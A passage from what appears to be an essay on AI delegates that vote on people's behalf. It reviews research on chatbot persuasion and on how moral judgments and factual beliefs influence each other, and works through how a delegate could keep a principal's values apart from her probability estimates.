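| First | Participants knew in advance that it would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| First | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | The model tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
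| Second | It argued with facts and reasons | 14.6 |
| Second | It sent one tailored message with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | It talked about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Removing the facts weakened the model's effect far more than any other change. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so the conversation's length or tone may still matter a little. Even people who called their theory very important to how they see the world lowered their confidence by about eight points when the model used facts, which counts against the view that people hold such beliefs only to signal their identity.

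Many people will revise their beliefs if someone answers their actual reasons, which is encouraging for the step of facts-only updating in which delegates do the same. But these studies didn't test the later steps. Costello and colleagues measured only belief in the conspiracy theory. A person who becomes less sure that the government staged an attack may distrust the government as much as before. DiGiuseppe and Robison likewise measured agreement with claims about the economy. Someone could accept that "Buy American" policies don't make the country richer and still want them out of loyalty to local factory workers.

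Other experiments measure preferences but not factual beliefs. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about subjects such as postal voting. Those who defended their own view against a chatbot moved further towards the other side than a small group who defended theirs in an essay. The chatbot may have corrected their beliefs about fraud, or persuaded them to care more about making voting easy. The study measured their positions and their feelings towards opponents, but not their beliefs about postal voting, so it can't show which happened.

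An experimenter could separate changes in people's factual beliefs from changes in their values the same way as for a language-model delegate, by asking them to assume particular levels of fraud before and after the conversation and checking whether their verdicts stay the same. But people may not accept the assumptions.

### When the verdict comes first

These experiments are harder to interpret because people's moral judgments can shape their beliefs about an act's consequences, as well as the other way around. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) gave people moral dilemmas in which an act that seems wrong in itself might do some good. One kind was the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway tram by causing another person's death. Others concerned real political issues, such as capital punishment. The more wrong people thought an act was in itself, the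 less good they expected it to do.

That pattern alone doesn't show whether the moral or the factual views came first. In another study, participants read essays arguing that capital punishment was moral or immoral in itself. The essays changed what readers believed about its costs and benefits, although they gave no information about its consequences. The link between moral and factual views was also stronger among people who had firm convictions and thought themselves well informed. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, the researchers found this "particularly disheartening" because such people include much of the political and media elite.

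*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* (Liu, Wojcik and Ditto) suggests that people find it uncomfortable to think that a wrong act could have good results, so they adjust their beliefs about the facts until the conflict disappears. Groups with different values then end up with different factual beliefs. *What Is Right Is Right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto) adds that people construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral views and that social life reinforces them. A person who gives up one justification may soon hear another from a friend.

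If this is right, an unchanged verdict after a correction has another explanation. Someone may overestimate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration. Correcting the number would then leave the dislike in place, and Hopkins, Sides and Citrin thought this might explain their results.

The evidence that factual beliefs produce moral judgments is weaker if judgments can also produce beliefs. Royzman and colleagues found that students who expected incest to harm the siblings' relationship usually condemned it. But some students may have condemned it first and expected harm as a result. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and reply that such students would still have a reason for their verdict, so they wouldn't be dumbfounded. That is a fair reply to Haidt, but a delegate also needs to know whether the expectation of harm led to the verdict. If it came from the verdict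 instead, removing it might not change the verdict.

The same applies to the dispute over genetically modified food. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein object in *No Absolutism Here* (2016) that perceived harm predicts the judgments of absolutists, who think such food is wrong in itself, far better than disgust does. Even if they are right, absolutists may believe the food is dangerous because they already think it is wrong.

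A changed moral judgment does not prove that a fact changed it. A chatbot that persuades someone that rent control does no good may have convinced them with evidence about housing. Or it may have made rent control seem unfair to landlords, which left them more willing to believe that it doesn't work. In that case their values changed before their factual belief did, but a survey about the effects of rent control would record only the new belief. *Just the Facts* provides some evidence against this second explanation for conspiracy theories, where persuasion without facts had little effect.

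Psychologists disagree about how strongly values influence beliefs. Tappin (2018), in *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation*, tested whether Americans' political hopes and identities distort their factual beliefs and judged the evidence "relatively undiagnostic". One difficulty is that people who start with different information may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same study, even if they hope for the same result. Tappin argues that researchers should call a belief biased only after showing that it departs from a clear standard of good reasoning. The essays on capital punishment come closer to meeting this requirement than most evidence, because they gave readers no new facts about the death penalty's effects.

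### Facts that a delegate can accept

A delegate can assume imaginary facts that people find hard to accept. If a clerk tells K to assume that the drug-consumption rooms are certain to cut deaths, K puts the probability at 1, gets a score of +4 and supports them. Ruth, asked the same question, can't believe the probability is above 70%, so she opposes them. Anyone who tested K by comparing the two answers would mark it as unfaithful, even though it had represented her values correctly.

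But K gets +4 only if the clerk correctly recorded Ruth's objection as 6 points. A clerk who assumed that Ruth fully believed the stipulation when she said "no" would have recorded her objection as more than the 10 points that the rooms would otherwise earn. K would then have to hold that mistake fixed, however much it learned about the rooms. The clerk can reduce this risk by asking Ruth, after each stipulation, how likely she really thinks it is. If she says 70%, her refusal shows only that her objection is greater than 15 × 0.7 − 5 = 5.5 points. It might also help to describe a city where the rooms have worked for years, as the researchers did with a world of safe modified food, and then ask her again.

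Some principals may not want a delegate that always follows the evidence. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo describe three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for a belief that the evidence didn't support. For example, a principal might think they ought to believe that a friend is innocent of a crime. A delegate that updates only on facts could respect that loyalty by making sure the friend gets a good lawyer and a fair hearing, without raising its estimate of the chance that the friend is innocent. But if the principal insists that the delegate also believe the friend is innocent, the delegate can't both satisfy them and update on the facts.

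The influence of values on beliefs matters most when delegates start from their principals' own probabilities, as in the shared-evidence version. Suppose Ruth gives the rooms a 30% chance of cutting deaths, but would have given them 50% if she didn't object to toleration. After a successful pilot that is right eight times in ten, K moves from 30% to only 63% and votes no. If it had started from 50%, it would have reached 80% and voted yes. K votes no because it has counted Ruth's dislike twice, once in her values and once in her probability.

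Giving every delegate a common probability would stop K from counting it twice, but it would also discard whatever Ruth knows, and a low estimate alone doesn't show that she is biased. The clerk could test for bias by showing her the same pilot results with the subject changed, say to whether supervised swimming prevents drownings. If she trusts the results more when they concern swimming, and can't explain why such a study should be more reliable, her dislike of the rooms has probably affected her estimate.
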